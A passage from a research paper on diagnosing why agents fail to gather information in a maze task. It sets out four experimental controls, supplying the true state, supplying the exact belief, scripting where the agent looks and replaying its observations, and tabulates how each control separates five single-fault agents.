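Researchers can narrow down the cause by supplying the true state, supplying the exact belief, scripting where the agent looks, or replaying the agent's observations through a sound filter. The table applies these four controls to the maze with a sign near the entrance and a reward on one side of a fork. Each agent has a single fault, and without help they all turn correctly half the time. The first three columns give the percentage of correct turns under the first three controls, and the last gives how often a sound filter could identify the reward's side from what the agent saw.

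| Fault | True state supplied | Exact belief supplied | Agent led to the sign | Observations replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too sure of one side to read the sign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unsure, but puts no value on information | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Reads the sign but misinterprets or forgets it | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Never met the sign in training | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows the right side but turns at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

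Only giving the agent the exact belief distinguishes an overconfident agent from one that puts no value on information. Giving it the true state removes any reason to look, and leading it to the sign makes the decision for it. With the exact belief, the agent still has to decide whether to look. An agent that misreads the sign and one that forgets it produce the same row, but showing the sign again at the fork would help only the one that forgets.

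Existing studies use some of these controls. MNIST-PRO supplies the true state as the full image and replays the observations as assembled pictures. In the text version of *Theory of Space*, GPT-5.2 did better after scripted exploration than after its own, so much of its difficulty came from where it looked. Zou and colleagues use a form of replay when they swap belief trackers. The exact belief is the hardest to supply, because someone must compute it and the agent must be able to use it. A trained Dreamer actor has no input for such a belief, and retraining it with one would also change what it explores.

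Researchers can add missing episodes to the training data to test whether an agent scores poorly because it lacks experience. Six and colleagues did this for DreamerV3 by starting it with recorded episodes, and it did better overall than when it learned from scratch. Its low scores when learning from scratch were therefore partly due to what it had happened to experience.

Real agents can have several faults at once, so correcting only one may not change the score. If an agent skips the sign and would also forget it, its score improves only when researchers both lead it to the sign and repair its memory.
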